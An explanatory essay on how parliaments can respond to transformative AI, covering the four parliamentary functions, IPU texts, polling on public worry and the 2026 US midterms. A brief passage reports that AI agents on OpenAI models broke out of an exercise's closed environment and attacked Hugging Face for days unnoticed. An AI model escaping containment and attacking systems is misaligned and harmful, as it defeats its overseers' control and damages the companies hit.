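# Parliaments and Public Concern about Transformative AI

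## What can a parliament do about AI?

A parliament, or legislature, is the assembly in which elected members make a country's laws, approve its budget, question its government and speak for their voters. Parliaments began dealing regularly with artificial intelligence (AI) after chatbots reached a mass public at the end of 2022. The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the world organisation of national parliaments, keeps a running list of what they have done, *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025), which covered 68 countries in May 2026. An entry can be a national law or a seminar, so the count is a better guide to interest than to results. Many entries concern AI that people already use, and deepfakes (convincing fake images, audio or video of real people) appear often. It is much less clear what a parliament can do about AI that might change society as a whole, or that its own makers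 might fail to control.

### Terms and risks

Transformative AI is any AI, however it works, whose effects on society would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The term is awkward to use in a law because the models it covers change with every major release. Superintelligence is a possible AI that surpasses humans in nearly all intellectual work.

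Frontier AI, transformative AI and superintelligence don't necessarily occur together. A frontier model may change little, and AI could transform an economy without being superintelligent if it did ordinary office work cheaply enough and in enough places. One possible route to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with little or no human involvement.

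Researchers still disagree about what the risks of AI are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them, according to *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing for British members of parliament (MPs). Five societal risks matter most for a legislature.

Loss of control would mean that highly autonomous AI systems pursued goals people never intended, and people could no longer stop them. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, has warned that AI capabilities could outpace the human ability to oversee them, though AISI says it is "highly uncertain" about the pace. Misuse, the more familiar danger, means people using AI to do harm. For an event on *Extreme risks from AI*, the IPU named cyberattacks, including risks to nuclear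 command, and help for non-experts who want to develop biological or chemical weapons.

*A Democratic Approach to Global Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety* (Read, 2023) cites an estimate by the bank Goldman Sachs that generative AI could expose 300 million jobs worldwide to automation, meaning that AI could do some or all of the work, though many of these jobs may survive. Another worry is concentration of power, in which a few companies, or the few people who run them, end up making decisions that belong to everyone. Volker Türk, the United Nations human rights chief, told the UN Human Rights Council that a handful of men hold almost unlimited power over AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*).

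Damage to democratic debate affects parliaments most directly. Cheap machine-written text makes it easier to fake a grassroots campaign, and members learn what voters think partly from letters and consultation responses. Politicians can also dismiss real evidence as fake. Read describes an Indian state politician who claimed that AI had fabricated a recording of him accusing party colleagues of corruption; experts thought the recording was probably genuine.

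Experts disagreed in 2023 about how seriously to take the worst outcomes, and they still do. Read quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10% to 25%. He also quotes Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, who said it was premature to discuss making AI safe before anyone had a design for AI at even the level of a dog. Systems have improved a great deal since then, which weakens LeCun's objection that the discussion was premature, but legislators can't infer from that progress how likely a catastrophe is.

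### Four functions

Parliaments are usually described as having four functions: lawmaking, oversight, control of the budget and representation. In 2023, Read considered how each applies to AI, and most of his proposals can now be compared with real cases.

A parliament can pass laws that make companies' promises legally binding. Read has suggested licences for companies that build frontier systems, legal standards for safety and transparency, independent audits that include tests for dangerous capabilities, and a rule that developers spend a significant share of their research budget on safety and ethics. In December 2024, Brazil's Senate approved a broad AI bill that sorts AI systems by risk, would place strict rules on the riskiest and would set up a new regulator. The other house, the Chamber of Deputies, then formed a special committee on AI, which began hearings in June 2025. Passing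 a law through two houses takes time, and the technology continues to change during the process.

Oversight, which the British call scrutiny, means questioning and checking the government. It also covers private companies, either directly or through the government. Members use written questions, debates, inquiries and hearings, and in many countries a committee can compel witnesses to attend. In late 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, appeared before the Liaison Committee, which brings together the chairs of the House of Commons committees. According to IBTimes UK, he told them that AI could eventually develop itself with little or no human involvement, set out four safeguards that he wanted other countries to agree to, and announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. A session like this puts the government's position on record so members can return to it later, but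 it does not ensure that the safeguards take effect.

Parliament's control of the budget deserves more attention. A regulator without staff can't audit anybody, however good the law, so Read wanted MPs to check that regulators and audit bodies have enough money to monitor AI, and that the budget also pays for safety research and public education. In Ireland, the government has spread enforcement of the European Union's AI Act over 15 existing regulators, with a new office to coordinate them. The Irish parliament's AI committee recommended strengthening those regulators' capacity in December 2025, according to the IPU's *Parliamentary oversight of AI* (2026). The recommendation is a form of oversight, but acting on it will presumably cost money. Parliaments can also use the tax system to encourage AI. A Colombian bill, for example, would give tax incentives to companies that train their employees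 in it.

Representation means bringing the public's views into decision-making. Members hold local meetings, answer letters and take evidence from people outside politics. In March 2024, the Australian Senate set up a committee on the adoption of AI. The committee invited individuals to write in with their experiences and opinions, and held six public hearings. In November, it recommended legislation on high-risk uses, along with protection for workers' rights. Some parliaments go further and use citizens' assemblies, in which residents picked by lot hear evidence and make recommendations.

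How hard a parliament can press depends partly on the constitution. In a parliamentary system, such as Britain's or Ireland's, the government comes out of parliament and stays in office only while a majority there supports it. Ministers answer questions in the chamber, and members can bring the whole government down with a vote of no confidence. In a presidential system, such as that of the United States, voters choose the head of the executive separately and for a fixed term. Congress can't dismiss a president over a bad AI policy, since impeachment is a remedy for serious wrongdoing. It can refuse money, pass laws that bind the president's agencies and investigate, and the Senate can reject nominees. (South Africa has a president too, but its National Assembly elects the president and can vote him or her out, so in this respect it belongs with the parliamentary systems.)

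The majority in a parliament usually keeps the government in office, and ministers often control much of the timetable. This limits parliament's use of its power to remove a government, which formally gives it a stronger hold over the executive than Congress has. An American president can face a Congress controlled by the other party, whose members have strong reasons to investigate. On AI, a British committee can therefore usually get a minister to appear before it but has trouble forcing a law on an unwilling government. Congress can write its own AI law, but then needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses.

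### The case for a special role

In the same 2023 brief, Read argued that parliaments in particular should matter for AI safety, even though governments have the experts and companies have the models. He wrote the brief for the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British public body that supports democratic institutions abroad, and timed it for the AI Safety Summit that the British government held on 1 and 2 November 2023. The summit's agenda was misuse of frontier AI and loss of control over it.

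He starts from the claim that introducing a new technology into society is a political act, because someone has to decide which risks are acceptable and who gets the benefits. If the industry defines the safety measures, it makes that decision. Societies did not leave such decisions about medicine or nuclear power to the industries themselves. Elected members have the legitimacy to decide and an ongoing connection to the people who will live with the result.

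Read also argues that disinformation, surveillance and concentrated power are already weakening democratic institutions, and that a society that loses those institutions also loses its means of controlling frontier AI later. He therefore wanted the summit to add a sixth objective, protecting democratic systems.

After the summit, the Foundation reissued the brief with a foreword by its chief executive, Anthony Smith. He expected parliaments to be important in "voicing public concerns around societal risks" and in helping the public discuss what living with transformative AI would mean.

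The argument about legitimacy seems right, but the one about timing is only half convincing. A healthy democracy is probably a condition for controlling frontier AI, yet it doesn't follow that work on today's harms prepares a parliament for loss of control, and committee time is so short that deepfakes could use up all of it. Read also acknowledged that certain legal powers would be useful only in countries with an advanced AI sector. Companies know far more than legislators, he noted, which invites regulatory capture, where an industry steers its own regulator. In his judgement, democracies were not yet set up to deal with the safety problem at all. Much of what he recommended was therefore preparation. He wanted training for members, cross-party groups and public consultations within a year, then specialised committees, in-house experts and trials of citizens' assemblies within five.

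Read's background is relevant to weighing his argument, because the Foundation's business is supporting parliaments and he had spent 15 years in that line of work. He argues from the purpose of parliaments, and in 2023 there was little track record to test his argument against.

### What the IPU asks of parliaments

The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), founded in 1889 and now made up of 184 member parliaments, has since taken up the idea. Its meetings produced three texts on AI between October 2024 and April 2026.

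The resolution *The impact of artificial intelligence on democracy* (2024) has the most formal weight, because the IPU's full Assembly adopted it unanimously in Geneva on 17 October 2024. A Canadian and a Tanzanian member presented it to more than 650 parliamentarians from 135 parliaments, according to *The Canadian Group of the Inter-Parliamentary Union leads the Inter-Parliamentary Union's resolution* (2024). In its 25 paragraphs, the Assembly asks parliaments to adopt strong legal frameworks for AI, with transparency, accountability and a remedy for people whose rights AI violates. It also asks them to review existing law for loopholes, act against deepfake intimate images, make citizens more aware of how AI affects democracy, and build their own capacity through training and specialised bodies. The delegates were also alarmed at how heavily big technology companies had lobbied to shape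 the rules. The resolution does not mention loss of control or weapons.

The *Kuala Lumpur Declaration* (2025) came out of a November 2025 conference in Malaysia attended by more than 200 parliamentarians and staff from 65 countries. Its 13 recommendations are closer to a work plan. It recommends that parliaments assess their own readiness for AI, train members continuously, find independent sources of expertise, create or empower bodies to scrutinise AI, and hold governments to account for their national AI strategies. Recommendation 3 calls for inclusive national dialogues "to define shared values and ethical boundaries on AI". This is very close to Read's 2023 wording, and by May 2026 Read was working as the IPU's AI policy consultant, so it would be a mistake to count the two as independent opinions.

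In the preamble, the participants go further than the 2024 resolution. They reject the concentration of power in a few hands and want governments and companies to agree rapidly on red lines that AI must not cross. They don't say what those red lines should be, and none of the 13 recommendations addresses the point.

*Report into the Role of Parliament in Shaping the Future*, by two Welsh participants, Blythyn and Price, describes a session on what parliaments can do with the powers they already have. The session concluded that members should use questions, inquiries, hearings and budget scrutiny to find harms early. Blythyn and Price thought that a lack of skill and confidence held parliaments back more than a lack of money. Price also warned his colleagues that they might lose a "war on time", because an AI system answers a citizen in seconds while a legislature takes months or years.

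The IPU's Standing Committee on Democracy and Human Rights adopted the motion *Advancing parliamentary action on artificial intelligence* in Istanbul on 18 April 2026. The committee asked parliaments to carry out the Kuala Lumpur recommendations, name members and staff for exchanges with other parliaments, take part in international talks on AI, and give members access to independent expertise.

None of the three texts is binding. The IPU can't make law for its members, and the wording is persuasive ("urges", "invites", "calls upon"). The participants at Kuala Lumpur could not commit their parliaments, and the Istanbul motion came from one committee. The closest thing to enforcement is in the Declaration, which asks parliaments to report progress by 1 June 2026 and the organisers to publish a status report by 1 August.

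All three also predate the event that many later debates refer to. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of the closed environment of an exercise and, with many other agents, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. According to *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, the attack went on for days and nobody noticed until Hugging Face raised the alarm.

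By late October the IPU had published an issue brief on the role of parliaments in addressing extreme risks. But its Assembly had other priorities when some 700 parliamentarians met in Arusha, Tanzania, three months after the attack. They passed resolutions on disability rights and on climate disasters in the Himalayas. According to OTS's *Verantwortungsvolle Staatsführung bei 153. IPU-Versammlung im Fokus* (2026), their closing declaration on good governance mentioned AI as an example of the new technologies that parliaments should engage with more.

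## What worries the public about AI, and how much should it count?

Most people in the United States and Britain tell pollsters that AI worries them. Many of them probably still vote on the cost of living, and people can easily support controls on AI when the burden falls on someone else. A poll that measures worry doesn't measure how high people rank the issue or what they would give up to reduce the risk. Legislators need to know both before they decide how much committee time or public money to spend on AI.

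### How worried people are

In September 2026, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked American adults about the pace of AI development. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% thought it was "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". In December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) cited the 64% figure as part of the background to Congress's plans for AI.

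The majority for "too fast" in the AP-NORC poll probably isn't just a reaction to the Hugging Face attack two months earlier. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had already found 63% in February. Pew also offered "not sure" as an answer, and 16% chose it. AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%, which leaves almost no room for the undecided. Some people who aren't sure probably pick "about right" when a poll doesn't offer "not sure". The majority for "too fast" therefore looks solid, but the number who are content with the pace depends a good deal on which answers the poll offers.

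Fox News asked registered voters about the use of AI rather than its development (*Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*). RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the January result as 59% "too quickly". YouGov (2026) found the highest figure, 71%, in the second week of May.

| Poll of Americans | Date | What the question was about | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
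|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, from RealClearPolling | January 2026 | Use of AI | 59% | 33% | 6% | – |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February 2026 | AI's advance | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| AP-NORC, from the Los Angeles Times | September 2026 | AI's development | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |

Anybody who put these polls in a line and called it a trend would be making a mistake, since the questions differ.

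Offering a middle option changes the results more. Pew has asked for years whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in late June, found that 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% were equally both. In a survey by Gallup (2026) with Bentley University, 39% thought that AI does more harm than good, and 52% thought it does equal amounts of each. The share who thought it does more harm was 40% in 2023 and 31% in 2025, so American worry has not risen every year.

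Much of the public's feeling about AI seems better described as ambivalence than fear. In the spring, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens, "Which of the following describes how you feel about advances in artificial intelligence (AI)?" Respondents could choose more than one answer, and many did; 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 38% "skeptical". Brookings, drawing on a collection of about 1,800 survey questions, also found that many people hold mixed or even inconsistent views.

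The most detailed British evidence is *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), which the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on data and AI, produced with the Alan Turing Institute. They surveyed 3,513 UK residents between 25 October and 24 November 2024 about eight specific uses of AI, rather than AI in general. Concern had risen for all six uses that they had also covered two years earlier. For systems that assess eligibility for welfare, it rose from 44% to 59%. People still thought the benefits outweighed the concerns for assessing cancer risk, police facial recognition and assessing loan applicants.

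The wording of survey questions matters in Britain too. In King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), seven in ten of the public said they were worried about AI's economic impact. The Tony Blair Institute, which wants Britain to adopt AI faster, reported in *What the UK Thinks About AI* that 39% saw AI as a risk to the economy and 20% as an opportunity. It surveyed a large sample of 3,727 adults in mid-2025, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust*. Some of the gap may reflect a real change in opinion over a year, but it is also easier to say you are worried about AI than to call it a risk rather than an opportunity.

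Neither country is typical of the world. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of opinion research, found that people in China and India are often more positive than Americans and Britons. When Pew asked its concerned-or-excited question in 25 countries in 2025, about half of adults in the United States and Italy were mainly concerned, compared with 16% in South Korea, so South Korea's parliament can't rely on American polls to judge how worried its own public is.

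### Which worries lead

Jobs are at or near the top of public worries about AI almost everywhere pollsters ask about them. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), seven in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and the youngest adults were the most pessimistic. YouGov surveyed 2,911 UK adults in December 2025 for Diffusion.Au's *UK Compass*. According to the summary in Diffusion.Au's *UK AI Compass*, 74% expected fewer jobs and 10% expected more.

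People worry much less about their own jobs than about jobs nationally. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported in September 2026 that 27% of American workers feared technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points from a year before but still far short of seven in ten. In an April Fox News poll, 56% of voters thought AI hurts job creation in the United States, while only 30% thought it hurts their own lives (Balara, 2026). These answers are consistent, since a country can lose a lot of jobs while most people keep theirs. They mean that much of the worry about jobs is about the country as a whole.

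Public concern is also partly about who runs the companies. In mid-May, CBS News (2026) and YouGov asked 2,064 adults what AI companies and developers are trying to encourage AI's use for. They found that 78% said to replace human workers and 78% said to give the companies and developers more power, but 71% also said to make scientific and medical advances.

People report encountering fraud and fakery that may involve AI, as well as fearing it. In the Ada Lovelace survey, 61% said they had, at least a few times, come across false information online that may have been generated by AI. 58% said the same of financial fraud, and 58% of deepfakes. For each of these harms, at least a fifth of people couldn't tell whether AI was involved, but 94% were very or somewhat concerned about such content spreading. Children's use of AI is another concern, and 67% of people in the Diffusion.Au survey wanted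 tighter restrictions on it.

Loss of control is the hardest worry to measure. About eight in ten Americans told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. Only about half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China. "Human control" is hard to oppose and could also mean a doctor checking a diagnosis, so the result is weak evidence that eight in ten fear a superintelligence. In the Ada Lovelace survey, 63% were uncomfortable with AI making decisions that affect their lives, which is a worry about systems already in use. One of AP-NORC's respondents, a Minnesota truck driver, named losing his job as his main concern and then brought up *The Terminator*, and many people probably have both worries.

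The order of worries also depends on the list people choose from. In the poll RealClearPolling reported in February, 29% said higher electricity costs were their biggest concern as AI improves, 24% said blackouts, and 21% said job losses. Power supply doesn't come up in most other polls because pollsters don't list it as an answer.

### Priority and cost

The evidence is less clear on how high people rank AI among the issues a government could deal with. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), only 6% of senior congressional staff expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues in the midterm elections, against 93% for inflation. That survey measures staff's beliefs about voters, which can be out of date. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, found AI to be a bigger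 election issue than guns, climate change or abortion.

AI could have passed climate change as a public concern and still rank far below the top issues, though. According to UA.News' *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections*, Gallup asked 1,057 registered voters in October 2026 how important various issues were to their vote. Half called the economy extremely important, and half said the same of healthcare. Climate change came last of the 11 topics, at 29%.

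Asking people what they fear produces yet another ranking. Chapman University in California surveys Americans about their fears every year, and in 2026 it included questions about AI for the first time. According to the Bengali magazine Kishor Alo (2026), the fear that AI will harm the political process ranked third, at 51.9%, just ahead of a loved one falling seriously ill. The fear that AI will harm the economy ranked seventh. Even people who are very afraid of these harms may not choose a candidate because of them.

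In several polls, large majorities would accept slower AI development in return for more care or regulation. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports that eight in ten American voters preferred careful development, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. In the 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if that meant slower progress (The Daily Beast, *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*). In the King's College London survey, two-thirds of the British public wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slows development (ITPro, *British public deeply fearful of AI*). Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, found that nearly three-quarters wanted slow, heavily regulated development and just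 under two-thirds wanted a pause. The institute campaigns for these policies, so its poll deserves more caution than the others, although its results are consistent with theirs.

Most respondents don't see slower progress in AI as a loss to them. David Byler, a pollster at Noble Predictive Insights, said in Mountain Media News' *Most Americans want government to regulate artificial intelligence* that an ordinary person with an ordinary job doesn't "lose anything by regulating AI". His firm had surveyed 2,527 registered voters in April 2025. He may be wrong about the economics, since slower AI could mean later medicines or lower growth, but he is probably right about how respondents see it.

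The Ada Lovelace survey came closest to asking people what they would personally give up. The researchers told respondents that AI can make decisions faster and more accurately than humans but that nobody can always explain how, then asked which they preferred. Only 8% put accuracy ahead of an explanation. This is a real trade-off, because a less accurate system could miss a respondent's own tumour. But the researchers gave no error rates, and people might answer differently if an explanation meant, say, one more missed cancer in every hundred. Legislators have good evidence that people are worried but very little about how much they would pay, because none of these polls named a sum in taxes or higher prices.

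### Why lay concern might deserve weight

The argument from imposed risk is that people should have some say in risks they didn't choose, regardless of how much they would pay or whether they judge the danger correctly. Most people would agree that a family living next to a chemical plant should have some say in how it runs, since the family, unlike a mountaineer, may not have chosen the risk. If frontier AI could go badly wrong, everybody is in that family's position, and a few companies control the source of the risk. Nobody can ask eight billion people individually for their consent, so elected representatives are the obvious way to give them a say.

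Many people feel they lack a say in decisions about AI. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, half said these decisions did not represent their views and values, and 27% said they did. A later survey by the same institute, cited in the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, found that 60% of UK adults felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions about AI. The argument for giving people a say does not support giving them a veto, because blocking a technology also imposes something on people, such as the patients who would have benefited from it.

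Lay people may also notice things that experts leave out. The psychologist Paul Slovic made the best-known case for this in *Perception of Risk* (1987). It described studies where people ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, put nuclear power first, while experts put it 20th. Their estimates of yearly deaths were broadly similar to the technical ones, so errors about the death toll don't fully explain the gap. The lay groups also considered whether a hazard could kill many people at once, whether those exposed had any control over it, and how well anyone understood it. Slovic thought these were legitimate concerns that the experts' figures omitted.

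Facial recognition is a fair test of his view. In the Ada Lovelace survey, 39% of the public were concerned about police using it, but that average alone would hide the higher figures among Black people (57%) and Asian people (52%). Two-thirds of Black respondents worried about false accusations. Other research has found that some of these systems classify darker-skinned women less accurately than white men, so the people who worry most have good reason to.

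However, people can't raise concerns about uses of AI they don't know exist. Only 18% had heard of AI that helps decide who gets welfare benefits, compared with 93% for driverless cars. A parliament that took its agenda from public concern would hear plenty about cars and little about benefits, where a mistake can leave somebody without money for food. To learn about those mistakes, it would need to seek out the people affected.

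### Why it might not

Most people don't know much about AI, by their own account, which is an obvious objection to giving their worries much weight. When Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans in March how much they knew about it, 34% said "just some" and 19% "hardly anything". If ignorance were the main cause of the worry, people who use AI a lot should be fairly relaxed. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, and found that 42% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade and 17% a positive one. Among people who never use AI, 46% expected a negative effect and 11% a positive one. Heavy users were still more negative than positive, by 34% to 23%. Chapman University also found that 46% of weekly users were afraid of AI's effect on politics, compared with 55% of people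 who never use it.

People who are more familiar with AI tend to worry less about it, but much of the worry remains. Familiarity may not be the cause, since people who dislike AI avoid it. Using a chatbot every day also isn't the same as understanding one. GovAI's review found that people who understand AI better are often more optimistic but can be more concerned about particular risks.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a stronger objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that when an outcome is vivid and frightening, people respond to how bad it would be and hardly notice how likely it is. He called this probability neglect. He drew on an experiment in which Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid an electric shock. The median answer was $7 for a 1% chance of the shock and $10 for a 99% chance. Sunstein therefore wanted specialists, somewhat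 insulated from public alarm, to weigh costs against benefits.

Slovic joined Dan Kahan and two other colleagues in a reply, *Fear of Democracy* (2006). They argued that people's fears about risks such as guns or nuclear power follow from their views about how society should work, so an expert who "corrects" a fear may be overruling a value. Sunstein answered that values should count, but that many misplaced fears are mistakes about facts.

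How much a public worry about AI should count depends largely on whether there are facts to check it against. In the Ada Lovelace survey, 69% worried that driverless cars would be unreliable, and 34% saw fewer accidents as a benefit. Cars have crash records, so a legislator should check them before giving much weight to the 69%. Sunstein's approach works well in this case. Loss of control has no comparable record, and experts disagree about it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they fell into two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Many had never heard of basic ideas in AI safety. Nobody can show that the public overestimates this risk without a reliable estimate of it.

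Lay estimates are still unreliable. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at a Harvard event about a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Among the 89 people who completed both questionnaires, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment from unimpeded AI development was 50% before the event. It rose to 70% after a talk, a two-sided conversation and questions. Among people with little prior knowledge, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The audience chose to come, so the survey is weak evidence about the public at large, but an estimate that can move 20 points in an evening shouldn't be used in a risk assessment. Sunstein seems right about probabilities, though his preferred alternative is weaker for frontier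 AI than for arsenic in drinking water.

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich objects more directly to involving more people in more decisions about AI. He argues that most of these decisions don't need democratic approval to be legitimate, that public participation duplicates existing governance, and that it takes time and money, which creates injustices of its own. He adds that the public has moral blind spots and that participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompt people to demand it. He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

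The point about duplication is weak for frontier AI in Britain, because the country still had no general AI law when the Ada Lovelace researchers published. The point about legitimacy applies much better to minor design choices, such as a chatbot's typeface, than to a company's decision whether to build something it thinks could be catastrophic. In *"Democratizing AI" and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice* (2024), Ting-an Lin partly answers the point about injustice. She distinguishes between democratising the use of AI, its development and its governance, and finds that some versions could reduce injustice while others might entrench the power of those who already have it.

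Himmelreich is more convincing on cost and blind spots, and the finding that only 18% had heard of AI in welfare decisions supports him. His objections are weaker against parliaments than against mass participation, because voters elect members partly so that they don't have to study every issue themselves. The surveys also suggest that the public would like something close to his alternative. In Ada Lovelace polling from late 2025, 89% of people in the UK supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, according to CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*. In the Fox News poll of December 2025, only 24% of American voters wanted Congress to be the one to oversee AI.

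Politicisation is another danger. Once an issue becomes identified with one party, people tend to take their view of the facts from their side, and each new government may undo the last one's rules. AI has not become very politicised. In the Annenberg survey, majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans said that the government had done too little to regulate it. *Artificial intelligence* (Sippy, Margetts and colleagues, 2025), a British study, examines how political orientation shapes attitudes to AI. According to NatCen, the research centre that published it, around seven in ten people would feel more comfortable with AI under laws and regulations, and this view was widely shared across political orientations.

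The United States, however, shows signs of a partisan split. In YouGov's poll at the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. By September, AP-NORC found that about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said it was developing too fast. Different question wording could explain some of the change, and so could President Trump's arguments against a slowdown between the two polls. Most people in both parties still supported human control of AI and protections for workers, and about four in ten Americans trusted neither party to handle AI.

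## How does public concern reach a parliament?

Voters can remove a legislator who ignores them, but they have only one vote to express their views on every issue. A letter or petition can be about AI alone, though the member who receives it may do nothing. Campaign groups meet legislators in person and suggest what to ask for, and legislators then raise the subject in debates, where a minister has to reply. Public concern about AI changes as it passes through these stages, because at each one somebody decides what the public is concerned about.

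### Elections

The American midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were the first big electoral test for AI. Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House of Representatives and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In an NBC News exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, as cited in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Lau and colleagues thought voters had apparently given lawmakers a mandate to deal with AI.

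Data centres house the computers that companies use to train and run AI models, and people object to them for reasons that may have little to do with AI. Someone whose electricity bill has gone up, someone who fears superintelligence and a builder who wants the construction work could all have called "AI and data centres" a major factor. The answer doesn't show why the issue mattered to them or which way it influenced them. So at most 56% of voters considered AI itself a major factor, and the true share could be far lower.

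Journalists disagreed about which issue the voters' answers concerned. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, split the 56% into 23% "crucial" and 33% "major" and reported both as answers about data centres alone. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) did the same in its headline. But Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* put the 56% under a heading about AI as a factor. If reporters read the question differently, voters probably did too.

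The evidence about data centres alone is much clearer. In the NBC poll, 76% said they would oppose a new one in their community. Ballots in ten states carried 41 local measures to restrict data centres, and by Free Press Journal's account voters sided with the industry on only one of them, in Harwood, North Dakota. (Counts differ between trackers.) These voters were deciding on a definite proposal, so it is easy to tell what they meant. But a vote against a local data centre is weak evidence of support for controls on the AI models it runs.

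Advocates interpreted the result in line with their own organisations' causes. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres stand for voters' fear of "being replaced by AI", along with their worries about energy prices. Lori Lodes, the president of Climate Power, told reporters that the issue had "defined affordability". Climate Power later promoted a separate exit poll by Hart Research, in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters (NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026)). Steinhauser could still be partly right, because data centres are one of the few parts of the AI industry that people can see.

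Voters can also consider an issue a major factor without making it a top priority. Nazzaro and Frazin report that the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy topped voters' concerns, and that data centres were one of several other factors. This helps to reconcile the 56% with the earlier finding that only 6% of senior congressional staff expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues. An exit poll that asks about each issue separately allows voters to express concern about many at once.

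An approaching election can change policy before anyone votes. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had said that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but as opposition grew, he announced that Texas would stop issuing new permits for data centres. He still lost to Gina Hinojosa, who called it a pause "in name only". PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres also won the governorships of Ohio and Georgia. In Michigan, William Lawrence won a seat in the US House after campaigning mainly against local data centres. He also called for a pause on AI development, so people who voted for him only because of the data centres also helped send a supporter of a pause to Congress.

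### Letters and petitions

By convention, British MPs take up letters only from their own constituents, so each letter they take up comes from somebody who can vote against them. Members of the House of Lords, the unelected upper house, have no constituents, so anybody can write to them, but voters can't remove them. Members of either house learn more from a letter about what happened to the writer, such as losing her work as a translator, than from a copy of a campaign's template, which mostly shows that the campaign is well organised.

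Petitions let people show a parliament how many of them support a request. On the UK Parliament's website, a petition with 10,000 signatures gets a written response from the government, and MPs consider one with 100,000 for a debate. They don't have to hold the debate, and it can't change the law. A petition outside the official system needs a member to raise it in parliament. Baroness Foster, an unaffiliated peer and former first minister of Northern Ireland, did this for a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific and public consensus. She told the Lords that 800 prominent figures and more than 100,000 other people had signed it. Signatures are good evidence that many people care enough to sign, but they don't measure how many would refuse.

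### ControlAI's campaign

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, approaches legislators directly. In January 2026, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones said that more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties backed its British campaign. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the number had passed 125 by the end of July. Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the Lords, leads the campaign in Parliament.

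Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, shows some of ControlAI's methods. On 8 January, Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, thanked the group for helping him prepare his speech. In the same debate, Baroness Ritchie, a Labour peer, credited briefings from its policy advisers. Three weeks later Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, also Labour, thanked ControlAI when opening another debate, and Baroness Foster thanked it too. The group had supporters in both the Conservative and Labour parties, which makes it harder for either party to dismiss the cause as the other's.

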